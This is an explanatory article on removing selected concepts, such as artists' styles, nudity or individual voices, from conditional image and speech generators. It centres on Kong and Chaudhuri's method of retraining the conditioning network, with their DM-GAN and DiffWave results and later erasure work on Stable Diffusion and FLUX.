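# Removing Selected Concepts from Generative Models: How Far One Procedure Carries Across Image, Audio and Other Architectures

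## How generative models take instructions, and what it means to remove one

A conditional generative model is a neural network that produces an image, a recording or a passage of text in response to an input. This input, called the conditional and written c, can be a sentence, a class label or a few seconds of somebody's voice. Such models learn from very large collections of examples, and they pick up things that some people don't want them to reproduce, such as a living painter's style or a private person's voice. Concept removal means altering a trained model so that a request for one of these things (the target concept) no longer produces it, while all other requests work as before.

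Mathematically, the model is a family of probability distributions p(x|c), one for each conditional c. A generator of handwritten digits with ten labels has ten distributions, while a text-to-image model has one for every possible prompt, including prompts that never occurred in training. Kong and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, point out that all the distributions come from one network with one set of weights, so nobody can delete them individually. They also state the usual assumption that a small change in c changes the distribution only slightly. Removal instead requires the distribution to change sharply between a forbidden prompt and similar harmless ones.

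### Where the conditional enters

How easily an engineer can make that break depends on where c gets into the network, and designs differ a good deal on this.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a vector of random numbers into an image without the many small steps of later designs. DM-GAN, the text-to-image GAN that Kong and Chaudhuri worked with, generates images of birds from captions. A text encoder turns the caption into one vector for the whole sentence and others for the words. Three generators then run in sequence, at 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side, each with its own conditioning network. The first conditioning network joins the sentence vector to the random input, and the other two merge the word vectors with the image from the previous stage. Each generator receives H(c), the output of its conditioning network H for the caption c, and not c itself, so H is an obvious place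 to intervene.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. In the older kind the denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image representation and then enlarges it again. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, added the prompt to it through cross-attention. With φ(z) for the half-finished image inside the network and τ(c) for the encoded prompt, each such layer computes

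$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(c), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(c), \quad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The queries Q come from the image and the keys K from the prompt. How well a query matches a key determines how much of that word's value vector V goes to that image position. Stable Diffusion 1 works this way. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, notes that the denoising step number enters that model separately, through addition in other blocks. The matrices W_K and W_V therefore handle only the prompt, so an engineer who wants to change what a word does can target them.

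Diffusion transformers with joint attention lack that convenience. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, argues that feeding a fixed text representation into the network is not ideal. Its model puts text tokens and image tokens into one sequence, and every token can read from every other. Text and image keep separate weights, but the text tokens now change from layer to layer in response to the picture. A condensed summary of the prompt is also used, together with the step number, to scale and shift the activations. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) describes how some blocks in FLUX, a later model of the same type, are "single-stream", meaning that text and image share the same projection matrices and none of those matrices is specific to text. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading text-to-image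 models now use joint attention, though earlier diffusion transformers mainly used cross-attention. Knowing that a model is a transformer is therefore not enough to tell how it takes in the prompt.

Autoregressive image models build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Some predict one token at a time, left to right and top to bottom. Others predict the whole image at a tiny resolution and then at larger and larger ones. For that second kind, Voronov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *Switti*, give the formula

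$$p(s_1,\dots,s_N \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}, c),$$

where s_i is the image at scale i. The conditional appears in every factor, but it does not count equally in all of them. When Voronov and colleagues switched the prompt partway through, the change had hardly any effect on the content of the image at the last two scales. Their own model, Switti, takes in text through cross-attention and a pooled summary, so in this respect it is closer to the old U-Net than to Stable Diffusion 3.

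Speech models differ most, because the target is often a voice, and a voice may not have a name. DiffWave, the other model in Kong and Chaudhuri's experiments, turns a spectrogram (a chart of the energy at each frequency over time) into sound. The spectrogram determines both the words and the voice, and each of DiffWave's 30 layers receives it through its own small conditioning network. Zero-shot text-to-speech models instead copy a voice from a short sample. In *Voicebox* (2023), Le, Vyas and colleagues stack three inputs frame by frame: the noisy speech under construction, the sample recording, and the sequence of speech sounds to pronounce. One matrix projects the stack into a transformer, which can then mix all three freely. Because Voicebox has no speaker labels, removing a speaker means targeting a region in the space of possible recordings rather than redirecting a word.

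### Classifier-free guidance

Many of these generators rely on a sampling technique that removal methods borrow. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a diffusion model while replacing the conditional, at random, with an empty token. One network thus learned to predict the noise both with the conditional, ε(z,c), and without it, ε(z). The sampler computes both at each step and combines them:

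$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon(z,c) - w\,\varepsilon(z) = \varepsilon(z) + (1+w)\,[\varepsilon(z,c) - \varepsilon(z)].$$

The bracket is the difference that the conditional makes, and the guidance strength w multiplies it. A larger w gives images that fit the conditional better and vary less. If an altered model makes the same prediction for the target prompt as for the empty one, the bracket is zero and raising w has no effect. A sampler can also steer away from the target without any change to the weights, by subtracting the target's bracket. Switti, which is not a diffusion model, uses guidance too, except at the last two scales, where Voronov and colleagues found that it slowed generation and could worsen fine detail.

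### Filtering, unlearning, concept removal and inference-time removal

Papers and policy documents run these four together, often under the single word "unlearning", and they do different things.

Filtering leaves the generator unchanged. A classifier or word list either blocks the request before generation or checks the output before the user gets it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that an output filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains the information.

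Unlearning, in the strict sense, removes the influence of selected training data from a model. For a training procedure A and a dataset D, the ideal result of removing a subset D_f is A(D∖D_f), the model trained from scratch without that subset. An unlearning method tries to approximate this model at lower cost. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey by Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), gives a formal tolerance for the approximation. The probability of any outcome under either unlearning or retraining may exceed e^ε times its probability under the other by at most δ.

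This definition, though precise, is wrong for most requests to stop a model producing something. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set has no unlicensed Mickey Mouse images, just personal photographs from places like Disney World, but the model can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse. Voices are a harder case because, as Kim, Kim and colleagues observe in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), a zero-shot system can clone a voice from a three-second clip even if that voice was never in the training data. Deleting a person's recordings and retraining would not remove that ability.

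To remove a concept by changing weights, the owner alters the model until a request for the concept yields something else, whether or not the concept came from particular training examples. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the weight changes into fine-tuning, which takes many training steps, and closed-form edits, which compute the new weights directly from a formula. Kong and Chaudhuri, who retrain only the conditioning network, call their version redaction to distinguish it from unlearning.

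Inference-time removal changes a model's computation without changing its weights. The operator may adjust the encoded prompt, the guidance or the activations while the network runs. For voices, *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) presents a method that steers the activations tied to a speaker's identity while trying to preserve prosody and emotion. The method, which the paper calls speaker unlearning even though the weights don't change, works on speakers both inside and outside the training set.

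The distinction matters most when the owner hands the weights to someone else. Filters and inference-time methods are extra code around the model, so the recipient can run the model without them. This is Kong and Chaudhuri's main argument for editing weights. Strict unlearning and weight-based concept removal change the weights the recipient gets, but the changes aren't permanent. The recipient can train the model further, and Sarwar and colleagues cite diffusion studies in which forgotten concepts came back after later training. The distinction matters less to a company that keeps its weights and sells access. Such a company even benefits from inference-time removal being reversible, because it can undo a mistaken block at once.

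### Suppression, preservation and how researchers measure them

Every method has to suppress the target and preserve the rest. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, write both demands in a form that does not depend on the kind of output. In simplified notation, let p be the original model, p′ the altered one, and h(c,x) a score from 0 to 1 for how far the target is present in output x. Suppression means a small value of

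$$R = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{target requests}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p'(\cdot|c)}\,[h(c,x)],$$

and preservation a small value of

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{other requests}}\,[d(p'(\cdot|c),\,p(\cdot|c))],$$

where d is a distance between distributions. Either is trivial without the other. A model that outputs only static has R = 0, and a model that nobody has touched has D = 0. Feng and colleagues also define a stricter version of each. For suppression they take the worst case over paraphrases and other transformed requests. For preservation they give extra weight to requests that lie close to the target but ought to survive (other Impressionists, say, if the target is Monet), since over-removal is most likely there.

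R covers only the requests that somebody has listed as targets. Kong and Chaudhuri concede that an innocent prompt such as "a day in the park" might, very rarely, produce a violent image, and that their method does not prevent this. A model may therefore still produce the content from other prompts, even if the removal succeeds completely on the listed ones.

Nobody can compute R and D exactly. Researchers estimate them with automatic measures, of which these are the most common:

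- CLIP score: how well an image fits a text, according to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It should fall on target prompts and hold steady on the others.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance): how far apart two sets of images are in their overall feature statistics. Lower means more alike.
- Detector counts: how often a classifier finds the target in the outputs. For nudity the usual detector is NudeNet, which labels exposed body parts.
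- Speaker similarity: how close two recordings are according to a speaker-recognition network.
- Word error rate: the errors a speech recogniser makes on the generated speech, as a share of the words in the intended text.

Le and colleagues report a word error rate of 1.9% and a similarity of 0.681 for Voicebox, against 5.9% and 0.580 for VALL-E, an earlier zero-shot system. Comparing such figures across papers is risky because the same measure can be calculated differently. Esser and colleagues, for example, calculate FID on features from CLIP rather than Inception, the network the measure is named after. Each measure also misses whatever its underlying network misses, so a nude that NudeNet fails to detect counts as a success.

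### Controllability and generality

The usefulness of a removal method depends on its controllability and generality. Controllability is how much the owner can choose which concepts to remove, how many to remove at once, how strongly to remove them, and what to replace them with. Generality is how well the same procedure works for other concepts, architectures and kinds of output. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a formula that rewrites the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V in Stable Diffusion 1 may give fine control over many artists' styles, but it can't be applied to Voicebox, which has no cross-attention.

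Feng and colleagues argue that the kind of output should not be the main way to organise the subject, because one can specify a target and a change to p(x|c) without mentioning it. That holds for stating the problem, but carrying out a removal means editing a particular matrix or activation, and the designs above do not all have the same ones. In 2023, Kong and Chaudhuri called their method universal for a class of models and said that most current architectures kept the conditioning network separate from the main generator. Joint attention has since become the norm for leading image models. These models still have a text encoder, which gives an owner at least one separate part to change, but after the encoder the text and the image go through the same attention layers. There is little direct evidence on generality. Sarwar and colleagues find that most studies use few base models, narrow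 sets of concepts or a single architecture, and that audio and video have had comparatively little attention.

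## Retraining only the part of the model that reads the instruction

Kong and Chaudhuri seem to have been the first to claim that a single removal procedure works for both images and speech. Their work builds on their earlier paper, *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* (2022), which covers generators that take no instructions. In that method, the owner describes the outputs to remove, and further training restricts the generator to the rest. The paper left conditional models to future work. These models have too many distributions to treat one by one, so in Kong and Chaudhuri's 2023 method the owner selects conditionals (requests) instead of outputs. The owner lists the requests that are very likely to lead to unwanted content, and the edited model handles each one as if the user had asked for something else.

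### The goal

Let Ω be the set of forbidden conditionals, and let ĉ be the replacement that the owner picks for a forbidden conditional c. If G is the original generator and G′ the edited one, the goal is

$$p_{G'}(x\mid c)=\begin{cases}p_G(x\mid \hat c) & \text{if } c\in\Omega,\\ p_G(x\mid c) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The replacement has to be an allowed conditional. If the owner forbids "a blue bird" and replaces it with "a red bird", a user who asks for a blue bird gets a red bird that the original model would have drawn. The edited model does not have to learn to generate anything new, since the original can already produce everything the definition requires.

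In a model with a separate conditioning network H, it is enough to swap H for a new network H′ with

$$H'(c)=\begin{cases}H(\hat c) & \text{if } c\in\Omega,\\ H(c) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and leave all the other weights alone. When this equation holds exactly, the generator receives for c precisely what it would have received for ĉ, so its output follows the right distribution whether it makes pixels or sound waves. The claim to universality rests on this step. The type of generator plays no part in the argument, as long as H is the only route from the conditional to the output.

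Chaudhuri called the approach "more controllable" in the UC San Diego news item *Fighting AI Fire with ML Firepower*, and the owner can indeed choose a replacement for every forbidden request. But the owner must also supply the weights, at least part of the training data, and either a list of the forbidden conditionals or a classifier that recognises them. For a closed model, Kong and Chaudhuri believe filtering is the only option.

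### An exact formula for class labels

In the simplest case nobody has to train anything. Suppose a model has k labels, with label i represented by a vector v_i of k numbers, and suppose these vectors are linearly independent. Suppose also that H is affine, which means that it multiplies its input by a matrix M and perhaps adds a constant. The constant cancels out below, so take H(v) = Mv. The owner wants label j to behave like label m. The new matrix M′ must satisfy

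$$M'v_i = Mv_i \;\text{ for every } i\neq j, \qquad M'v_j = Mv_m.$$

Consider the difference D = M′ − M. By the first condition, Dv_i = 0 for every label except j, so each row of D is perpendicular to k − 1 independent vectors in a space of k dimensions. Only one direction is perpendicular to all of them. Call it u. Every row of D is a multiple of u, which means that D = ωuᵀ for some column of numbers ω. Putting this into the second condition gives ω(uᵀv_j) = M(v_m − v_j). The number uᵀv_j cannot be zero, because u would then be perpendicular to all k vectors and would have to be zero itself. Dividing by it gives

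$$M' = M + \frac{M(v_m-v_j)\,u^\top}{u^\top v_j}.$$

Take two labels with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1), and

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original signals are Mv₁ = (3, 0) and Mv₂ = (4, 2). To redirect label 1 to label 2, the owner needs a u perpendicular to v₂, and u = (1, −1) will do. Then uᵀv₁ = 1 and v₂ − v₁ = (0, 1), so M(v₂ − v₁) = (1, 2), and

$$M'=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

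M′ gives the intended signal for both labels. M′v₁ = (4, 2), the old signal for label 2, and M′v₂ = (4, 2), the same as before.

The determinant of M is 6 and that of M′ is 0, so the rank has dropped from 2 to 1. In general, M′ gives v_j and v_m the same output, so it sends their difference to zero. If the labels were all distinguishable before, each redirected label lowers the rank by one. In the example, M′ turns any input (a, b) into (4a, 2a), so no input can now produce (3, 0). Since M′ was made using only Mv₂, nobody can work out from M′ what the old signal for label 1 was. Kong and Chaudhuri show in an appendix that this is an advantage over Erased Stable Diffusion, a method from the same year that trains an image model to steer away from the target. The ideal result of that training is a simple mixture of the original model's predictions, so a little algebra on the edited model recovers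 those predictions.

The generator behind M′ still has its original weights, so anyone who bypasses the edited layer and gives it (3, 0) directly will get label 1. So will a recipient who replaces M′ with a copy of the old M.

To redirect several labels, the formula uses a separate u for each. If the label vectors have more dimensions than there are labels, u can be any direction that is perpendicular to the other label vectors but not to v_j. If each label is a "one-hot" vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the edit simply copies the replacement label's column of M over the forbidden label's column. Kong and Chaudhuri tried the formula on a small GAN trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With a single edit to the part of the first layer that handles the label, they redirected 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 9, 8, 7 and 6. In the sample images, those four digits changed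 as planned and the other six stayed the same. The algebra already guarantees this result, so the experiment is more a test of the code than of the method.

### Training an approximation

Text prompts and recordings don't come as a short list of independent vectors, and the networks that process them are not single matrices. No formula gives H′ there. Kong and Chaudhuri instead train it by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher is the original H, and the student H′ minimises

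$$L(H';\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{c\notin\Omega}\,\lVert H'(c)-H(c)\rVert+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c\in\Omega}\,\lVert H'(c)-H(\hat c)\rVert.$$

The first term penalises any change in the student's output for allowed conditionals, and the second penalises the distance between the student's output for a forbidden conditional and the teacher's output for its replacement. A larger λ shifts weight from preservation to removal. The large generator stays frozen during training. The teacher supplies the targets for both terms, so training needs captions or spectrograms but no matching pictures or sound recordings.

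The approximation has two weaknesses that the exact formula doesn't. The loss measures distance between conditioning signals, and a small error in the signal may change the picture a lot. H′ also has to change sharply between a forbidden caption and a similar allowed one. A network the size of the original H may be too small to learn that, so both experiments add layers.

### Removing words from a bird generator

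For images, Kong and Chaudhuri used DM-GAN, the three-stage bird generator introduced above. Its training set has 8,855 photographs with ten captions each. A forbidden prompt is any caption that contains a chosen word or phrase, and its replacement is the same caption with that word or phrase swapped for another. For instance, they replaced "blue" with "red" in one run and "long beak" with "short beak" in another. For "blue wings", they also matched "wings that are blue". The swap is otherwise mechanical, so when they replaced both "yellow" and "red" with "black", "the yellow and black bird has a white belly" became "the black and black bird has a white belly".

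Kong and Chaudhuri couldn't train the three conditioning networks together, because the second and third depend on the image from the previous stage. In *DM-GAN* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2019), the network computes a weight g between 0 and 1 for each word from the word vector and the average of the image features, then stores a mixture of g parts word and 1 − g parts image. A second network trained on the old first stage's output would get images of blue birds during training and red ones afterwards. So Kong and Chaudhuri retrain the first network, use the small images it generates to retrain the second, and do the same for the third. For a forbidden caption c, the student at each later stage gets c and the image that the edited previous stage makes for c. Its target is the old network's output when given ĉ and the image that the edited previous stage makes for ĉ.

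They then made three refinements:

- They put three LSTM layers (a type of network made for sequences) in front of the first conditioning network, to help it move forbidden sentence vectors to where the replacements lie. The later two got no extra layers, because Kong and Chaudhuri considered them expressive enough and because the first determines the initial picture.
- The first network predicts a mean and a variance and draws a random vector from the two. They froze the variance part, which cut the number of weights to train by about 32% and brought it back to the original size.
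- They raised λ steadily from 1 to 3 during training, a technique called λ annealing. The student thus learns under a heavier emphasis on preservation at first, and removal gains weight later.

The comparison method comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020). It treats one layer of a generator as a memory, a matrix W that maps "keys" (the features at one spot in the image) to "values" (what the layer outputs there). To give a key k* a new value, it adds a rank-one matrix Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ to W, where C = KKᵀ and the columns of K are all the keys. This is nearly the same algebra as the label formula. For the two labels above, C⁻¹v₁ is (1, −1), the same as u in the worked example. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so no direction leaves the values of all the other keys unchanged, and C⁻¹k* is the direction that changes them least in total. Closed-form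 edits of cross-attention in Stable Diffusion use the same kind of algebra.

Bau and colleagues designed Rewriting for generators that take no instructions, and it works well on them. One of their models, trained on photographs of churches, put visible watermarks in the middle of 64 out of 1,000 images and at the bottom of 26. A rank-one change to a single layer removed all of them. Watermarks should be removed from every image, but Kong and Chaudhuri had to adapt the method to a task in which the right output depends on the prompt. They suspect that this is the main reason for its poor results.

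The table gives the share of images that match the replacement caption better than the original, according to a pair of image and text encoders. The last two columns give the success rates of an automated search for altered captions that bring the forbidden content back. All redaction figures are for the basic version, without the three refinements.

| Words removed and their replacements | Training captions affected (of 88,550) | Match, original model | Match, Rewriting | Match, redaction | Attack success, Rewriting | Attack success, redaction |
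|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long beak → short beak; white belly → black belly | 10,377 | 5.2% | 51.4% | 83.6% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| blue wings, red wings → white wings | 732 | 4.1% | 15.1% | 71.7% | 97.4% | 65.7% |
| blue → red | 6,113 | 3.2% | 60.2% | 89.7% | 81.1% | 35.5% |
| yellow, red → black | 29,514 | 6.0% | 39.7% | 77.0% | 95.5% | 59.9% |

With all the refinements, the figure for "yellow, red" rises from 77.0% to 84.2%. Most of that gain came with λ annealing, and the extra LSTM layers added two to three percentage points. Training took about 30 minutes on one NVIDIA 3080, a consumer graphics card, compared with more than a day for DM-GAN itself.

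The lead over Rewriting is large, but 84.2% still means that about one image in six fits the forbidden caption better than the replacement. The test is also generous, because it compares only two captions and uses DM-GAN's own encoders, including the text encoder that feeds the generator. Kong and Chaudhuri report two other measures. In the first, they used a separate image-recognition network to compare each image with the original model's pictures for both captions, and 72.2% were closer to the replacement. The second is stricter, because the replacement caption must fit the image better than all of 100 random captions that don't belong to it. This was true for 49.2% of the images. Rewriting scored 5.0%, below the original model's 13.5%. Zhu and colleagues report that DM-GAN passes a nearly identical test on only 72% of ordinary captions, so the highest score one could expect here is well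 below 100%.

The evidence on preservation is weaker. Kong and Chaudhuri used the Inception Score, which rises when a classifier can assign each image clearly to one class and the images together cover many classes. On allowed captions it went from 5.22 to 5.36, which shows no sign of damage. But Rewriting scored higher, at 5.52, even though Kong and Chaudhuri describe its images as blurred and lacking sharp edges. The score also doesn't measure whether an image fits its caption, so a model that drew good birds of the wrong kind could score just as well.

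Kong and Chaudhuri conclude that their method is considerably more robust to attacks than Rewriting. Its attack success rates are lower, but much of the difference comes from Rewriting's worse starting point. An attack counts as successful when the image matches the forbidden caption better than the replacement, and many images already did so before any attack. For "blue", the share rose from about 10% to 35.5% with redaction and from about 40% to 81.1% with Rewriting. For "yellow, red", it rose from 23% to 59.9% with redaction and from 60% to 95.5% with Rewriting. An owner who releases the weights would probably not be satisfied with a removal that an automated search undoes between a third and two thirds of the time. Kong and Chaudhuri recommend combining their method with other safeguards, and they prove that for one family of generators no edit can reduce the probability of unwanted output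 to zero.

### Removing voices from a speech generator

Kong and Chaudhuri's second experiment, which they call text-to-speech, involves no text. Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020) explain in *DiffWave* that most text-to-speech systems work in two steps. One network turns the text into an intermediate form such as a spectrogram, and another, the vocoder, turns this into sound. In Kong and Chaudhuri's experiment, DiffWave is the vocoder. Anyone who wanted to fake a celebrity's voice with it would first need a spectrogram of that voice speaking the words, and could use the same spectrogram with a different vocoder. Later work on voice removal deals with zero-shot systems, which generate the voice themselves.

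DiffWave was trained on LJSpeech, a dataset of about 24 hours of one woman reading aloud. It can still render other voices because the spectrogram it receives as input contains their features. Kong and Chaudhuri picked five speakers from another dataset, LibriTTS, and removed their voices from the model one at a time, using four to six minutes of training speech for each. DiffWave had never trained on any of the five, so strict unlearning would have had nothing to delete.

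Each forbidden recording needs a replacement, which can't be made by swapping a word because the input is a spectrogram. Kong and Chaudhuri used the same speech in the LJSpeech reader's voice. They trained a voice-conversion model, CycleGAN-VC2, to convert the forbidden speaker's recordings to her voice while keeping the timing, because training uses short windows of sound and both versions of a window must contain the same syllables. To improve the conversion, they also transcribed the forbidden speaker's clips with a speech recogniser, Whisper, and used a speech synthesiser, Tortoise-TTS, to read the transcripts in the LJSpeech voice. These readings have different timing, so they can't serve as replacements, but they gave CycleGAN-VC2 better training data, with both voices speaking the same sentences. The measured results did not improve, though Kong and Chaudhuri thought the speech sounded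 slightly better.

DiffWave's 30 conditioning networks don't depend on one another, so they can all train at once, with the loss averaged over the 30. Each conditioning network first stretches the spectrogram to the length of the sound wave and then passes it through a convolution. Kong and Chaudhuri froze the stretching layers and trained only the convolution. In a larger version they replaced it with a gated module. If v is the stretched spectrogram, the module computes

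$$y = h_{\text{conv}}(v)\odot g(v) + h_{\text{conv}}(h_{\text{trans}}(v))\odot(1-g(v)),$$

where ⊙ multiplies number by number and the gate g(v) takes values between 0 and 1. With the gate near 1, the spectrogram goes through as it is. With the gate near 0, the block h_trans rewrites it first. Kong and Chaudhuri hoped that the module would learn to pass the LJSpeech voice and rewrite the forbidden one. At the start of training the gate is 0.5 everywhere.

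They measured removal by training a simple classifier to tell the forbidden voice from the LJSpeech voice in clips of about 0.7 seconds. "Recall" is the share of forbidden-voice clips that the classifier still recognises after the edit, so lower is better. They measured preservation by the quality of LJSpeech speech, using PESQ (−0.5 to 4.5), and its intelligibility, using STOI (0 to 100%). The unedited model scores 3.33 on PESQ and 97.8% on STOI.

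| Speaker | Recall, basic | PESQ / STOI, basic | Recall, gated | PESQ / STOI, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (woman) | 0% | 3.14 / 97.0% | 3% | 3.27 / 97.4% |
| 1578 (woman) | 1% | 2.14 / 94.4% | 3% | 3.24 / 97.4% |
| 1737 (woman) | 4% | 2.49 / 94.9% | 9% | 3.24 / 97.2% |
| 1926 (woman) | 16% | 3.06 / 96.3% | 16% | 3.04 / 96.6% |
| 1040 (man) | 52% | 2.85 / 95.7% | 35% | 3.03 / 96.6% |

For three of the women, the gated module restores nearly all of the lost quality but lowers recall by a few points. The results for speaker 1926 hardly change. The man's voice is much harder to remove. Kong and Chaudhuri tried several more settings for it, giving some of the 30 layers more weight than others, and recall ranged from 29% to 50%. The setting they consider best overall makes λ slightly larger in later layers and brings PESQ back up to 3.23, but recall is only 40%. This may be because a man's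 voice is further from the female replacement, though one man is too few to tell.

On one graphics card, training took under an hour for the basic version and about 100 minutes for the others, plus about two hours for the voice converter. Training DiffWave itself took two to three days on eight cards.

H′ should leave every allowed voice unchanged, but the only allowed voice Kong and Chaudhuri checked in these tests was the LJSpeech reader's. An edited model that turned every other voice into hers would score perfectly on both removal and preservation, even though it could no longer render other speakers. We therefore can't tell from the published numbers whether the edit removed one person's voice or every voice except the reader's. The bird experiment tests preservation better, because its allowed captions cover many kinds of bird.

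### What "universal" covers

Both experiments use the same goal and the same loss, and both leave the generator frozen. Kong and Chaudhuri designed most of the rest separately for each model:

| | DM-GAN (images) | DiffWave (speech) |
|---|---|---|
| How to make the replacement | swap words in the caption | convert the recording to another voice |
| Training order | three networks in sequence | 30 networks in parallel |
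| Added capacity | LSTM layers before the first network | gated module in every layer |
| Frozen part of the conditioning network | variance prediction | stretching layers |
| λ | rises from 1 to 3 over time | 1.5, or slightly different for each layer |
| Distance in the loss | squared differences | absolute differences |
| Training steps | 1,000 | 80,000 |

Anyone applying the method to a third model could reuse the equation but would still have to find a source of replacements, work out how the conditioning networks depend on one another, and decide where to add capacity. For a voice, finding a source of replacements took longer than the removal itself. The principle therefore carries over, but the engineering has to be redone for each model. The method is still more portable than the Stable Diffusion methods of the time, which, as Kong and Chaudhuri point out, needed classifier-free guidance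 or cross-attention, or had to retrain the entire diffusion network. DM-GAN and DiffWave have neither guidance nor the cross-attention of Stable Diffusion. But two models are a small sample, and neither is a transformer or generates text.

The paper limits the claim to models whose conditioning network is separate from the main generator. According to the paper, the method doesn't easily adapt to StyleGAN (a family of GANs best known for realistic faces), transformers with complex cross-attention layers, or networks that mix tokens from different media at the input. All of these partly combine conditioning with generation, so they have no self-contained H to retrain. Separation is a matter of degree, however, since DM-GAN's second and third conditioning networks also take in image features, and training in sequence was enough to handle that. Kong and Chaudhuri list transformers that use cross-attention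 for conditioning as future work, so they evidently didn't regard excluding them as final.

One way around it is to retrain the text encoder itself, as later researchers have done. The bird experiment left the encoder as it was and changed the networks after it. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) retrains the encoder with a two-term loss much like the one above. One term holds the encodings of safe prompts in place, and the other pushes the encodings of unsafe prompts away from where they were. There is no ĉ, so the owner can't choose what an unsafe prompt will produce. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet found at least 98% fewer exposed body parts on every set of unsafe prompts, and on five related diffusion models it found at least 90% fewer. This is good evidence that the idea carries over between models of one family. *MapRoute* (2026) comes closer to H′(c) = H(ĉ). It keeps the text encoder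 frozen and adds small modules after it, each of which learns a linear map from one target concept to a substitute.

Unlike the previous two results, those of Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, cover one of the architectures that Kong and Chaudhuri excluded. They retrained the first block of CLIP's text encoder so that the encoder maps prompts about nudity to random points in its output. They then put the altered encoder into FLUX, a diffusion transformer with joint attention, without further training. On one set of adversarial prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 88% to 38%, and on a set of more ordinary prompts it fell from 4.5% to 3.2%. Images for harmless prompts matched their captions as well as before. The effect was probably partial because FLUX also receives the prompt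 through a second encoder, T5, which the edit doesn't change. *EraseAnything++* (2026) likewise names T5 as a significant obstacle to moving older removal methods to FLUX. Diff-QuickFix, an older closed-form edit of the same CLIP encoder, did less when Lee, Kim and Hwang moved it into FLUX. It lowered the adversarial figure only to 58% and left the figure for ordinary prompts practically unchanged, at 4.4%.

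## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

Kong and Chaudhuri decided by hand which requests to forbid and what to replace them with. Later researchers have studied these decisions, mostly on versions of Stable Diffusion, and found that the choices affect how completely the target concept is removed and how much else the model loses.

### Specifying the target

| Target given as | What it catches | What it misses | Where it can serve |
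|---|---|---|---|
| a list of words | any prompt that contains them | synonyms, descriptions, chance appearances | models driven by text or labels |
| a set of varied prompts | paraphrases and common contexts as well | wordings far from the set, chance appearances | models driven by text |
| example images or clips | things that are hard to name, such as a voice | variants unlike the examples; it also tends to take in look-alikes | images, video, sound |
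| a classifier with a threshold | the content itself, under any prompt | whatever the classifier fails to recognise | any output that a classifier can score |
| a set of training items | what the model learned from those items | the same content learned from other items | any model whose owner has the data |

Most removal methods for image models start from a keyword. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, argue that a keyword is too narrow a target, because a model learns about a thing from many kinds of caption. They mixed random noise into the encoded prompt for a photo of a church and gave the result to unedited Stable Diffusion. At a noise ratio of 0.3, an image classifier still had "church" among its five best guesses for 91% of the pictures. The figure for a cassette player was 74%, and both fell below 10% only at a ratio of 0.8.

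So a whole region around the encoded word produces the object, and a keyword method trains on one point in it. The test used an unedited model, so it doesn't show that the rest of the region still produces the object after training, but attacks on edited models suggest that a good part of it does. Pham and colleagues removed ten celebrities by name with AP, a fine-tuning method, and had a vision-language model rate how much the resulting pictures resembled them. The rating was 13.6 out of 100 for ordinary prompts and 39.6 under a noise-based attack. Prompts that evoke Mario without naming him could also bring him back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *SELECT* that after the removal of "blood", a prompt with the associated words "red", "wound" and "stain" may still produce bloodstains.

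The obvious remedy is to train on many prompts, but it goes wrong if the owner varies only the target's side. Suppose training teaches the model to treat "Henry Cavill waving" as plain "a man". The model then learns to drop the waving along with the actor. Pham and colleagues therefore put the same context on both sides. With c for the context, c_e for the target, c_a for the replacement, and ε and ε′ for the noise predictions of the original and edited models, they minimise

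$$\lVert \varepsilon'(c+c_e)-\varepsilon(c+c_a)\rVert^2 .$$

"Henry Cavill waving" now becomes "a man waving", and the only difference left to learn is between the actor and the man. This was tested by removing five kinds of object at once with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the steering method mentioned earlier. In the table, an object counts as present if it is among the classifier's top five guesses.

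| Training prompts | Removed objects absent | Other objects present |
|---|---|---|
| keyword only | 75.4% | 63.4% |
| varied on the target's side only | 95.8% | 48.4% |
| varied in pairs | 82.1% | 91.2% |

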